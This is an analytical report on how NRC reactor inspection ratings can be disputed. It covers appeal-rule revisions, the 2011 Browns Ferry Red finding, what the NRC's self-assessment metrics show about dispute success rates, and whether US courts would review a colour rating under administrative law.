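The NRC first issued its appeal rules in April 2000, when the current oversight programme began. In November 2005 it revised them to emphasise that it has no obligation to consider new information after the final rating. It revised the main rating procedure on the same day to help staff finish on time.

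Duke objected to this combination in its Oconee appeal of May 2007. It welcomed the focus on timeliness but said the appeal process should also have changed to let licensees submit information that hadn't been available before the rating. In its decision that November, the NRC said it was evaluating the idea.

The next revision, on 31 January 2008, largely did the opposite. According to the agency's revision history, it added detail, including a section on prerequisites and two 30-day limits, one for deciding whether an appeal qualified and one for completing the review. The 2002 version already had a prerequisites section, so the NRC must have replaced or expanded it. The revision also sent the appeal panel's recommendations to the SERP and required both the regional administrator and a headquarters office director to sign the final decision.

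Uhle described the same revision as a "substantial contraction" of what licensees could appeal, and found no appeal that the NRC had accepted for review since then. She suggested that Duke's appeal might have prompted the revision, but said the public record was incomplete. The NRC's revision history has no entry about the modelling exclusion, so it doesn't show when the agency adopted the exclusion.

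The NRC later made two smaller changes. In June 2011 it clarified that licensees should submit additional information within a period agreed with staff, and in 2018 it clarified what staff must document when they reject an appeal.

Uhle's August 2019 letter was the background to the next revision, in January 2021. In *Change Notice 21-006* (2021), the NRC referred readers to its reply to NEI for context. The industry got only a small part of what it had asked for.

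| What NEI asked for | What the rules provide since 2021 |
|---|---|
| A reviewer who could reconsider everything the SERP had seen | The same three grounds as before |
| An appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, the NRC's most senior staff official | No such appeal, but more managers have to approve the letters |
| A chance to present the case in person | A public meeting, if the NRC has already accepted the appeal |
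| Rules in a management directive, which more senior officials review | Rules still in the inspection manual |

NEI called the broader review it wanted "sua sponte". Lawyers would normally call it "de novo", meaning that the reviewer considers the matter afresh.

The public meeting made an already tight schedule unworkable. Under NRC (2021), the agency had 30 days to complete an accepted appeal. The SERP and senior officials could use about 28 of them, and the meeting could take place as late as day 10. In November 2024 the NRC extended the deadline to 45 days and the time for scheduling the meeting from 10 days to 15. It also clarified the wording of letters to licensees that had accepted a preliminary rating. The grounds for appeal and the modelling exclusion did not change.

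### Who judges an appeal and who can bring one

Uhle's strongest complaint was that licensees have to appeal to the official responsible for the rating. She cited the NRC's principle that final decisions "must be based on objective, unbiased assessments of all information" and said it was hard to see how officials could be objective about their own decisions.

In the first step of an appeal, the regional administrator, whose own staff proposed the rating, decides whether the appeal qualifies. No appeal panel exists yet, so the rule that one member must be new to the case doesn't help a licensee whose appeal is rejected at this step.

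Since 2021, the regional administrator has not been able to reject an appeal alone. Both the director (or deputy director) of the Division of Reactor Oversight and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation should approve the rejection letter. The division's approval is a limited safeguard because the division has a vote on the SERP. The office director's approval is a better one, since the office director normally takes part in a rating only if the SERP can't agree.

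The complaint is less accurate for appeals that get past the screen. Even in 2019, the regional administrator shared the final decision with a headquarters office director, so licensees did not depend on one person. But the case still goes back to the SERP, where the Office of Enforcement has a vote, and that office's director also has to approve the outcome. The process adds more senior people but keeps the original decision-makers.

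NEI asked for a process that was fairer to licensees, but not for one that others could use. Neighbours, state governments and environmental groups can't appeal a rating they think is too low, and nobody can appeal a Green rating. So when NRC staff consider how well a rating would survive an appeal, they only have to worry that they rated the finding too high.

### Browns Ferry, 2011: a failed appeal that changed the finding

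In 2011, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) appealed a Red rating at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. On 23 October 2010, a valve in one of Unit 1's cooling loops had stayed shut when operators tried to open it. The same valve was needed to inject emergency cooling water into the reactor. The disc that blocks the flow had come off its stem, and the NRC concluded that the plant had violated its licence for 19 months.

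At the conference on 4 April, TVA blamed a manufacturing defect and said the valve would have opened in a few more moments, according to the Times Free Press, a Tennessee newspaper. The NRC issued the Red rating on 9 May, only the fifth in about a decade.

By then, the NRC had changed its account of what TVA did wrong. In its letter accompanying the rating, the NRC (2011) said that inspectors had first described the problem as poor design control and maintenance. In the final rating, the agency instead blamed TVA's in-service testing, the periodic tests that a national engineering code requires.

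TVA appealed on 8 June, the last day it could. It accepted that the valve failure was significant for safety, but argued that its testing programme was adequate and so there was no performance deficiency. This was a sensible argument, because the NRC can't give a fault a colour without a performance deficiency. A TVA spokesman told the Times Free Press that if TVA's programme was deficient, so was every other plant's.

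On 22 June the regional administrator, Victor McCree, rejected the appeal because the NRC had already considered TVA's arguments. However, he set up a panel to check that the agency had acted correctly, as Alabama Public Radio (2011) reported. The rules did not require the panel, but it gave TVA something close to the review it wanted even though its appeal had failed.

McCree gave the result on 16 August in the NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011). On the testing code, he conceded that NRC staff and industry experts disagreed about what it required and that it needed clarification. The NRC would deal with that question separately. He then restated the performance deficiency more broadly, as a failure to establish adequate programmes for making sure that motor-operated valves would work. The NRC had three main reasons:

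- A partial test on 31 October 2008, almost two years before the failure, had already produced evidence that the disc was detached. A more thorough review would probably have found the problem.
- TVA's written procedure for the test had no adequate criteria for deciding whether a valve had passed.
- TVA had left the valve out of a separate testing programme because it thought the valve never had to move in an accident. The NRC found that operators might have to close it to cool the reactor's containment.

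The rating remained Red, and the reactor stayed in Column 4. The risk estimate was based on the valve's failure, so it did not depend on which TVA programme was responsible. To remove the rating by this route, TVA would have had to show that it could not reasonably have found the fault at all, and the 2008 test made that very difficult.

TVA had good reason to question the NRC's reading of the testing code, but it ended up with a broader finding against it. TVA could not appeal the new version because McCree wrote that the decision was final. The NRC argued that its original inspection already supported the broader deficiency. That may well be right, but TVA's one appeal had challenged a different explanation.

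### Other ways to dispute the same finding

People sometimes use "appeal" for several other NRC procedures. Each has its own purpose, and none is a substitute for appealing a rating.

| Procedure | Who can use it | What they can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a violation | The licensee | Whether it broke a requirement |
| Backfit appeal | The licensee | Whether the NRC has imposed a new requirement without justification |
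| Petition | Anyone | Whether the NRC should take action against a licensee |
| Differing professional opinion | NRC staff | An agency decision or technical position |

A licensee can contest a violation at the regulatory conference or in its reply to the formal notice. A successful challenge doesn't necessarily change the finding's colour, because a finding can be based on the licensee's own standards without any violation.

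A backfit is a new or changed requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already licensed. If the licensee thinks the NRC has done this without justification, it can appeal first to the regional administrator or office director and then to the Executive Director for Operations. The Executive Director can appoint an independent panel, consider any evidence, and take up a case even if the licensee doesn't appeal.

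NEI wanted rating appeals to work the same way as backfit appeals. Uhle argued that both kinds of decision could force a licensee to change its equipment or procedures. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because a backfit can bind a plant for the rest of its life, while a rating's effects usually end with the follow-up inspection. Licensees therefore have more to gain from a slow and thorough appeal of a backfit. TVA's complaint that the NRC was demanding more than the testing code required was, in substance, close to a backfit argument.

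Members of the public can petition the NRC under section 2.206 of its regulations. According to an NRC letter, one petitioner concerned about the Browns Ferry valve asked the agency to suspend or revoke the plant's licence and to propose a fine against TVA and its chief executive, Thomas Kilgore. The petitioner cited the Red rating as a reason for tougher action and did not ask the NRC to change it. A petition is the closest thing the public has to an appeal, but it concerns what the NRC should do about a plant, and the rating is only part of the evidence.

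NRC employees can file a differing professional opinion, which a panel of other staff reviews. One employee did so over an earlier White finding at Columbia, where the dispute included the follow-up inspection. Inspectors had accepted the licensee's analysis of what caused the problem. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the licensee had settled on the cause before looking at similar past events, when it should have used those events to find the cause. The final version of its analysis didn't discuss the plant's own past events.

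The panel said it wasn't clear how the inspectors could have found this acceptable and upheld the employee's objections on the point. No licensee would have brought this challenge, because the employee argued that the NRC had been too lenient.

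## How often ratings change after a dispute

Only a few NRC ratings a year are high enough for a licensee to dispute at a conference. In 2022 the NRC finalised seven greater-than-Green findings, about 2% of the total. The yearly average of such findings since 2015 is about 70% below the average for 2000–2014, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). King, the NRC's executive director for operations, attributed much of the fall to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less risky, and some of it to new thresholds for security findings.

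The numbers have stayed small since 2022. Only five reactors were outside the top performance category for 2025. With so few cases, one more successful dispute a year can change the success rate a lot.

The rate also depends on which changes are counted. The NRC can change a preliminary rating after a conference or written response, change a final rating on appeal, or withdraw a finding or violation after a dispute. Many disputes of the last kind are about whether the licensee broke a requirement, not about the colour. The rates for these changes differ a great deal, but people sometimes quote one as if it were another.

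### Preliminary ratings

The NRC measures its oversight programme with 17 performance metrics, defined in *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023). None of them shows how often a preliminary rating changes, but subtracting one count from another gives a rough figure.

The NRC counts every final rating in its timeliness metric, E-3, if it first sent the issue to the licensee as potentially greater-than-Green, whatever the final colour. It used to count only findings with a final rating of greater-than-Green in a different metric, R-1. The difference between the two counts is the number of issues whose final rating was not greater-than-Green.

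From 2020 through 2022, the NRC sent licensees 16 findings as potentially greater-than-Green, and 12 kept a rating above Green, so four, or a quarter, did not. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* for each calendar year shows that four of four findings stayed above Green in 2020, one of three in 2021, and seven of nine in 2022.

The same subtraction doesn't work for 2023 because the NRC had by then widened R-1 to cover all final ratings on potentially greater-than-Green findings. Staff issued 17 of these ratings that year, according to the agency's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*.

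It would be a mistake to call the 25% a success rate for licensees, for three reasons:

- The NRC sends some findings to licensees without a colour, as "to be determined" or as an apparent violation. Some of the four may never have had a proposed White to overturn.
- NRC staff may have changed their own minds. The one greater-than-Green finding of 2021 appears to be a White at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, which means that a finding at Point Beach in Wisconsin must have ended lower. The NRC blamed the slow Point Beach rating mainly on its own staff, who disagreed about how to read the rating procedure.
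- The subtraction misses every change between two colours above Green. Dominion's success at V.C. Summer in 2023 would not show up in it at all.

The first two problems make the figure too high as a measure of successful disputes, and the third makes it too low. The metrics don't show which effect is larger.

Matching the preliminary and final letters for each dispute avoids these problems. A small sample of this kind has four disputes in which the licensee contested a stated colour and the final colour is public. One was at Columbia and three were at V.C. Summer, in 2000, 2023 and 2026. Two ratings fell by one colour, from Yellow to White, and two stayed White (the 2026 one almost certainly).

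Half is much higher than a quarter, but it is no more reliable as an estimate, because the sample has four cases, three of them from one plant, and favours well-documented disputes. The cases do show that conferences and written responses sometimes change ratings, which cannot be shown for appeals.

A full list would take a while to compile. The natural place to start would be the NRC's web page *ROP Evaluation*, which links to the agency's yearly self-assessments back to 2001, followed by the letters themselves. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* (2017) included a metric for whether the public could trace each greater-than-Green finding from discovery to final resolution, but the 2023 set no longer does.

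### Final ratings

Too few appeals exist to calculate a meaningful success rate. Uhle found no appeals that the NRC had accepted for review between January 2008 and her 2019 letter, and TVA's Browns Ferry appeal failed at the first step.

According to the metric reports, which cover the years after Uhle's letter, the NRC decided seven licensee disputes over findings or violations from 2020 to 2023. It described only one, the FitzPatrick case, as a dispute over a White finding, and the others as disputes over violations.

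FitzPatrick's licensee raised its concerns publicly in February 2021, before the rating was final. The NRC issued the White rating on 20 April, and the licensee then contested the notice of violation. The NRC rewrote the violations and the performance deficiency but kept the White rating, so it didn't consider the finding overturned. Much the same happened at Browns Ferry ten years earlier.

No appeal from 2008 to 2023 is known to have lowered a finding's colour. This is only weak evidence that the ratings were right, because the NRC reviewed hardly any appeals in full.

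### Withdrawn findings and metric R-3

The NRC has a metric for disputes over findings and violations that are already final. This metric, R-3, "Supportability of Inspection Findings", covers those that the agency later withdraws. The 2017 set had no such metric, and the agency overhauled its metrics in May 2020.

| Withdrawn in a year | R-3 result |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Green |
| 4 or 5 | Yellow |
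| 6 or more | Red |

These colours grade the NRC's own performance and are unrelated to the colours of findings. If one region has more than two withdrawals, the agency evaluates that region separately.

The NRC counts a finding as withdrawn if its colour changes on appeal, even if the finding itself stands. It also counts a violation as withdrawn if its severity level changes. It doesn't count a finding that is rewritten but keeps its colour, which is why FitzPatrick was not counted. If the agency withdraws a finding and a violation over the same issue, they count once.

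The most important exclusion covers withdrawals based on information the NRC didn't have when it finalised the finding. This is reasonable for checking whether staff did good work with the evidence they had, but it leaves out some of the cases relevant to how often ratings are wrong.

R-3 doesn't cover changes to preliminary ratings either. The NRC lowered V.C. Summer's proposed Yellow rating in December 2023 but didn't list the case among that year's R-3 disputes.

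| Year | Disputes decided | Upheld | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 1 (Grand Gulf) | 1 (Ginna) |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 (FitzPatrick) | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 (Callaway, Peach Bottom, Grand Gulf) | 1 (River Bend) |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Licensees won two of the seven disputes, or 29%. If the seven were a random sample of a larger set, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 71%. One of the two wins was only partial, because the NRC rescinded the River Bend violation but its staff planned to write a different one for the same issue.

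In 2021 the NRC counted two violations as overturned, although the licensee had never contested them. Both were minor violations from 2011, at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, and they had stood for ten years before NRC staff reconsidered and withdrew them. A success rate for disputes would leave them out.

R-3 has been Green every year, but its thresholds are hard to reach. They are based on the number of withdrawals, not the share of disputes that licensees win. If licensees had brought three disputes in a year and won them all, R-3 would still have been Green. It was Green in 2020, when they won half of their disputes.

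Detailed figures for 2024 are harder to give. Aird (2025), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*, reported that 16 of the 17 metrics were Green and the other, on staffing, was Yellow. R-3 was therefore Green, which means there were at most three withdrawals. Aird also reported that the Commission had let staff suspend their annual self-assessment report to it but required them to publish the self-assessment work they still do.

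### Metric R-1 and the "reasonably justifiable" audit

The NRC checks its ratings through R-1, an annual audit of the paperwork behind them. Staff assess whether an independent auditor could follow the paperwork and conclude that the rating was "reasonably justifiable", both technically and under the agency's procedures. R-1 is Green if they find no discrepancies, Yellow if they find one, and Red if they find two or more.

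The NRC's stated sources for the metric are its rating procedure and a report by its internal auditor, the Office of the Inspector General (OIG-16-A-21, *Audit of NRC's Significance Determination Process for Reactor Safety*, 26 September 2016). The NRC lists seven staff responses to that audit, the last from March 2020, two months before the overhaul of the metrics.

The yearly check can't be credited to the Inspector General alone. The NRC had the same audit in its 2017 metrics, labeled R-2, and cited only the rating procedure as its basis. In the 2017 version, staff were to follow up any outcome they judged "non-conservative", meaning a rating that was too low. The 2023 version calls for follow-up on any rating that staff can't reasonably justify, whether it is too low or too high.

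Until 2022 staff audited only findings that ended up greater-than-Green. The audit would have missed any finding that they had wrongly lowered to Green, and no licensee would have complained about the lower rating. Since 2023 the audit has covered every finding that started out as potentially greater-than-Green.

Staff audited 4 ratings for 2020, 1 for 2021, 7 for 2022 and 17 for 2023, and found no discrepancies in any of the 29. The Green result for 2024 means there were none that year either. This is decent evidence that staff document their ratings and that the documents make sense, but weaker evidence that the ratings are correct.

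When reasonable estimates for a finding fall on both sides of a threshold, an auditor could find either colour "reasonably justifiable". Licensees could therefore win a fair number of disputes even if auditors found zero discrepancies.

The auditors are also NRC staff, although the metric refers to what "an independent auditor" could conclude. The memos recording the audit are not public. Even if the auditors caught every bad rating, 29 clean results would be consistent with a problem rate of up to about 10%.

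### What a low or high rate can mean

The share of disputes that licensees win does not, by itself, show how accurately the regulator rates findings. As a hypothetical example, suppose that NRC staff initially rate 100 findings White, that 20 of them should be Green, and that anyone who reviews a disputed rating always gets the answer right.

| What happens next | Disputes reviewed | Ratings lowered | Success rate |
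|---|---|---|---|
| Licensees dispute all 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Licensees dispute only 40, including all 20 mistakes | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Staff correct 15 mistakes before the preliminary letter, and licensees dispute the rest | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Licensees file 100 disputes, but the agency agrees to review only 10, including 2 mistakes | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Staff rate the 50 findings nearest the line Green, including 18 of the mistakes, and licensees dispute the rest | 50 | 2 | 4% |

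Staff start with the same 20 mistakes in every row, but the success rate runs from 4% to 50%. The rows with the worst outcomes don't have the highest rates. In the fourth row, 18 findings wrongly stay White, yet the rate is the same as in the first row, where every mistake gets corrected. (The fourth row's rate would be 2% if it counted every dispute licensees filed.) In the last row, which has the lowest rate, 32 findings that should be White are Green, and nobody can appeal them.

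A low rate at the NRC could therefore come from sound ratings, narrow grounds for appeal, the two sides settling disputes early, or staff avoiding borderline findings, and each of these would leave different evidence.

The NRC could check whether its ratings are sound by having analysts who haven't seen the original colours re-rate a random sample of findings from the evidence. The sample would need to include Green findings, since disputes only test whether a rating is too high. R-1 comes closest to this, but its auditors start from the paperwork that staff wrote to support their rating.

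Narrow grounds for appeal would affect how many appeals licensees file, how many the NRC refuses, and why. Researchers could collect the reasons from the refusal letters. If most refusals cited the rule against disputing modelling assumptions, a low success rate would mostly reflect that rule. Uhle's count suggests that the grounds partly explain the outcomes of appeals, but she counted appeals that the NRC accepted, and licensees that expected a refusal may never have filed.

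Comparing the analysts' first estimate with the colour in the preliminary letter would help show how often disputes are settled early. The reason for any change would also need to be recorded, because staff can find their own mistakes. There is some evidence that much of the argument happens this early. The NRC blamed the late FitzPatrick rating mainly on extensive discussions with the licensee while staff were still defining the deficiency and assessing its risk. Both sides had made much of their case before the formal dispute began, which may be one reason the White rating held.

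Staff avoidance of marginal ratings is the hardest to detect because it produces no dispute. One sign would be many findings with a ΔCDF just under one in a million and very few just over it. Successful disputes would produce the same pattern, though, since a licensee can stop arguing once its finding is Green. The estimates staff made before hearing from the licensee can separate the two causes. A gap just above one in a million in those estimates would point to staff avoidance, while a gap that appeared only later would more likely come from the licensees' evidence.

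King provides an indirect check on avoidance. The NRC separately counts accident precursors, which are events or equipment problems that brought a plant closer to core damage, and its criteria for them have stayed fairly consistent since 2000. The yearly number has fallen by about 60% over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the rate of the programme's first five years. Greater-than-Green findings fell by about 70%, so most of that decline probably reflects safer plants rather than staff becoming more reluctant to issue such findings. The periods don't match exactly, and the difference could hide some avoidance.

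King's figures for Green findings suggest that the way staff read a threshold can change the number of findings a lot, at least at the bottom of the scale. He separated the findings that came to light because something went wrong at the plant from those that NRC inspectors identified themselves, which depend more on how inspectors interpret "more than minor". The first group fell by between 25% and 50% over 20 years. The second fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more from 2021 to 2024, partly because of the pandemic. King attributed the decline partly to the NRC's 2015 training, which taught inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently after large differences between regions. He considered greater-than-Green ratings more consistent because they get more review.

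Success rates will also soon become harder to compare over time. If the new Action Matrix rules lead licensees to drop their weaker disputes over White findings, a larger share of their disputes will succeed even if NRC staff rate findings as well as before.

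## When a court will hear a dispute over a rating

A licensee that has failed to change a rating through its conference and internal appeal can still try to sue. Before a US court considers whether the rating was right, it asks whether the NRC has finished deciding, whether the decision has legal effects, whether the licensee chose the right court and filed on time, and whether Congress left the matter to the agency. If the licensee fails on any of these points, the judges won't review the risk estimate.

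No US court appears to have ruled on an NRC colour rating. This weakly suggests that licensees expect to lose in court, since companies that spent millions on mock-ups to contest a White rating could have afforded a lawsuit.

The closest ruling concerned an NRC risk estimate used for another purpose. Carolina Power & Light wanted to expand spent fuel storage at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. The NRC compared risk calculations from an opponent, the company and its own staff, and decided that an accident was too unlikely to justify a full hearing. In a short unpublished order, the D.C. Circuit (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington, found no error. The court could consider the estimate because the NRC had amended the plant's licence. A White rating does not change the licence, so cases about other agencies are the best guide to how a court would treat one.

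### Final agency action

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts review "final agency action" if the person suing has no other adequate remedy in court. The Supreme Court gave the current test of finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have finished making its decision, and the action must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

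*Bennett* was about an opinion from federal wildlife officials to the agency that ran an irrigation project in Oregon and California. The officials had concluded that the project threatened two endangered species of fish and that the agency should keep lake levels higher. The opinion was formally only advice, but it was final because the agency risked breaking the law if it ignored the opinion and had legal permission for some harm to the fish if it followed it.

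The test for finality used to be easier for licensees to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court had earlier treated an action as final if it was definitive and had a "direct and immediate" effect on a company's daily business. A White rating would probably have met that standard, since it brings inspectors, paperwork and bad publicity. Under *Bennett*, the licensee has to show a legal effect.

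### Warnings that courts would not review

The facts in *The Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co., Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Edwards, 2003) resemble an early stage of a rating dispute. Commission staff investigated sprinkler heads that Reliable made for commercial buildings. In September 2000 they told the company that they intended to make a preliminary determination that the sprinklers were a "substantial product hazard", and asked it to take voluntary action. Reliable sued, arguing that its sprinklers weren't consumer products and so were outside the agency's authority.

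The D.C. Circuit refused to review the matter. The CPSC could not order Reliable to do anything without a formal hearing, and it hadn't filed a complaint. Reliable faced an unpleasant choice between fixing the sprinklers voluntarily and possibly having to defend itself later, but Edwards called this a practical consequence and not a legal one. He also rejected the argument that a company can sue earlier if it is challenging the agency's authority, because the company could raise that challenge at the hearing, where it might win and make a lawsuit unnecessary.

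The same court reached a similar result in *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012). The Food and Drug Administration had sent warning letters to makers of ear candles, hollow candles that people burn in their ears for supposed health benefits. It said the makers were selling unapproved medical devices and might face seizures or court orders. The letters failed both parts of the *Bennett* test because the agency was asking for voluntary correction and had not committed itself to enforcement, and because the letters did not change the makers' legal duties.

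The Fourth Circuit, another appeals court, took the same view of notices about fireworks. CPSC staff sampled fireworks that Jake's Fireworks imported between 2014 and 2018 and sent the company notices of non-compliance, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Fourth Circuit Sets Off Fireworks* (2024). In *Jake's Fireworks v. CPSC*, Motz (2024) treated the notices as preliminary staff views that the commission had not adopted.

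A preliminary White letter closely resembles these warnings because it is only a proposal. A final White letter is harder to classify because the licensee has no hearing ahead of it, unlike the company in *Reliable*.

### Decisions that courts did review

In *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), a couple in Idaho had filled in part of a lot to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered them to restore it. The Supreme Court held that the order was final because it required the Sacketts to restore the land under an agency-approved plan, required them to open the site and their records to officials, and exposed them to larger penalties if they refused. The agency had also denied their request for a hearing.

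*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* is the more useful case for a licensee because the agency had not ordered anyone to do anything. Three companies wanted to mine peat for golf greens on 530 acres in Minnesota. The Corps issued a formal determination that the land contained protected waters, because its wetlands had a significant connection to a river about 120 miles away. The companies would therefore need a permit. Chief Justice Roberts (2016) cited a study in which the average applicant for that kind of permit spent 788 days and $271,596.

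The Corps accepted that it had finished deciding. It could still revise the determination if new information appeared, but Roberts noted that this is true of many agency decisions and doesn't make them tentative. He found that the determination had legal consequences because a finding of no protected waters would have kept the companies safe from federal civil enforcement for five years, and the opposite finding denied them that protection. The companies also didn't have to mine without a permit and wait for the government to sue before they could challenge the determination, since they could have faced penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

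### Applying the test to a final White letter

A licensee has a good case that the NRC has finished deciding, because the agency calls the rating final, starts using it, and has no obligation to reopen it if new information appears.

The NRC's best reply is that staff issue the ratings, not the Commission. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument about a Federal Trade Commission staff letter, because the commissioners could still disagree with it. In a dissent that The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reprinted in part, one judge objected that the court had measured finality only "from the Commission's vantage point" and had ignored the letter's effect on the companies. The NRC's position is weaker than the FTC's was, because a licensee has no right to appeal a rating to the commissioners, so no rating would ever be final if staff decisions can't be.

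The harder part for the licensee is showing that a colour has legal consequences.

| What follows a final White | The licensee's argument | The NRC's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up inspection | The licensee has to admit the inspectors and pay for their hours | It already has these duties, and the NRC can inspect a plant with only Green findings |
| A move to Column 2 | The NRC has committed itself in writing to a response for each column | The Action Matrix is guidance, and managers can approve departures from it |
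| A written reply to the notice of violation | The licensee has to answer | That duty comes from the violation, and would exist without the colour |
| Damage to the plant's reputation | Investors and neighbours treat a White as official | This is a practical effect |

The NRC has the stronger argument on most of these points. A Green rating is not a safe harbour like the one in *Hawkes*, because a plant with only Green findings can still face inspections and enforcement. A White rating therefore doesn't take away any legal protection. A licensee also can't be fined for failing to accept a White rating, whereas the Sacketts could be fined for failing to restore their land.

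The inspection fees are the licensee's strongest argument in the table. NRC inspectors' time has cost roughly $300 an hour in recent years, so a 40-hour inspection would create a legal debt of about $12,000 that the licensee would not otherwise owe. But the NRC could have ordered the same extra hours without a White finding, and a court might well say that the debt comes from the inspection rather than the rating.

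A rating is also harder to challenge in court when the agency puts its system in guidance. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticised the "legal consequences" part of the test because it seems to keep courts from reviewing guidance until an agency enforces it. The NRC keeps its rating procedure and Action Matrix in the inspection manual. If it had put the matrix in a regulation that required a larger inspection after each Yellow, a licensee would have a much stronger argument that the colour changed its legal position.

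A court would therefore probably dismiss a lawsuit over a White finding, though *Hawkes* makes the outcome less certain than *Reliable* alone would. Challenges to bank ratings have had slightly more success, since an appeals court left some of them possible in *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017). The question is closer for a Red finding than for a White because the licensee has to meet with the Commission and commit to improvements in writing. An order to shut the plant down would clearly be final.

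### The route to the courts of appeals

Even a final decision must be challenged in the right court. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act covers proceedings for granting, suspending, revoking or amending a licence, along with some rulemaking. The Hobbs Act gives a party to such a proceeding 60 days to challenge the NRC's final order in a federal court of appeals. Under *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. NRC* (2024), the court can review the final orders that section 189 makes reviewable, including a refusal to let someone join a licensing case.

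A petition can fail because it is filed too early as well as too late. In *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. NRC* (2012), an environmental group challenged an NRC opinion that had rejected its legal arguments, but its other claims were still before the agency's licensing board. The D.C. Circuit held that the opinion was only an intermediate step. A licensee that went to court after losing one argument at a conference would have the same problem.

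It isn't clear that a colour rating belongs on this route, because a White doesn't grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence. If section 189 doesn't apply, the licensee would have to sue in a federal district court under the APA, as Reliable and Jake's Fireworks did. But the Supreme Court has read section 189 broadly. According to ELR's *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985), the Court held that challenges to the NRC's refusal of a citizen's petition should start in the courts of appeals. A refusal also leaves the licence unchanged, although the petition in that case had asked the NRC to suspend a licence. A cautious licensee might file in both courts, because the Hobbs Act deadline is only 60 days, while the normal deadline in a district court is six years.

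An internal appeal can take 105 days, so the 60-day deadline could pass before the NRC answers. Courts have usually let a timely request for reconsideration suspend the deadline, but no court seems to have decided whether an appeal under the NRC's inspection manual has the same effect. The licensee may not need to appeal internally first. Under the APA, an agency can require an internal appeal only if it has done so by rule and suspends its decision during the appeal, and the NRC's ratings stay in force during an appeal. A licensee that does appeal will probably have to wait for the result, because courts are reluctant to review a decision that the same party has asked the agency to change.

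### Who can sue after NRC v. Texas

Only a "party aggrieved" by an order can sue under the Hobbs Act. The Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a case about a licence for a private company to store spent fuel in West Texas. The state had commented on the NRC's draft environmental study. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local ranching and oil business, had also commented and had asked to join the licensing case, but the NRC refused. Both sued after the NRC granted the licence, and a lower court cancelled it.

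The Supreme Court held, six to three, that neither could sue. A party to a licensing case is the applicant or someone the NRC has admitted to it, and sending comments doesn't make someone a party. Fasken's remedy was to challenge the NRC's refusal to admit it, and it had already tried that and lost. The Court also rejected the argument that anyone can sue when an agency exceeds its powers. Such suits are allowed only where an agency violates a specific prohibition in a statute, so an ordinary mistake in a risk estimate would not qualify.

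The Pacific Legal Foundation's *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas* criticises the result because the NRC controls who gets into its proceedings, which gives it a large say in who can sue it. Eleven parties had tried to join the Texas case, and the NRC turned away Fasken and several others. The foundation campaigns against regulation, but its point is fair. The Court answered that anyone the NRC turns away can ask a court to review the refusal.

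In a rating dispute, the licensee would probably count as a party, since the NRC addresses the decision to it and hears its case, but the plant's neighbours almost certainly would not. Watching a regulatory conference does not make them parties, just as submitting comments did not make Texas one, and the NRC has no procedure for admitting them to a rating dispute.

Neighbours might have a better chance of a court hearing if section 189 doesn't cover ratings, because the APA lets any "person" harmed by an agency's action seek review, even if they weren't a party to the agency's proceeding. But they would then have to satisfy another rule.

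### Decisions the law leaves to the agency

Under the APA, courts can't review a decision that the law commits to an agency's discretion. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because it had not approved the drugs for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume that they can't review such refusals.

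The Court's reasons apply well to safety inspectors. An agency has to decide which problems matter most, whether it is likely to succeed, and where to spend its limited staff time, and courts are poorly placed to judge those decisions. An agency that refuses to act also isn't using its power against anyone. The presumption against review can be overcome if Congress has given the agency standards for when it must act.

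This makes it very difficult for the public to challenge a rating as too low. *Lorion* settled which court hears a case about a refused petition, but not whether the petitioner can get a review there. In 1988 another appeals court relied on *Chaney* when it declined to review the NRC's refusal to act against the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. A neighbour who thinks a White finding should be Yellow is in much the same position, because they are also complaining that the NRC should have done more.

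A licensee is in a better position because it is challenging something the NRC did. The NRC could still argue that a judge has no legal standard to apply, since Congress never mentioned colours and choosing which plants get extra inspection is a question of resources. The licensee could answer that the NRC set the standard itself when it published its risk thresholds, and that a judge can check whether staff applied them. This answer is stronger for a rating based on a risk number than for one that depended on whether the potential for harm was "substantial", as at Columbia. In either case, the NRC would reply that its manual doesn't bind it.

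### Reaching a court through an order or a penalty

A licensee that can't challenge a rating directly may be able to challenge it in a case about a later action, because under the APA a court reviewing a final action can also review the intermediate steps behind it. For example, if the NRC ordered a plant to shut down because of several ratings, the licensee could ask for a hearing, take the result to a court of appeals, and argue there that one of the ratings was wrong. The judges would have to consider this argument if the order depended on that rating. How closely they would check the risk estimate would depend on how far courts defer to agencies on technical matters.

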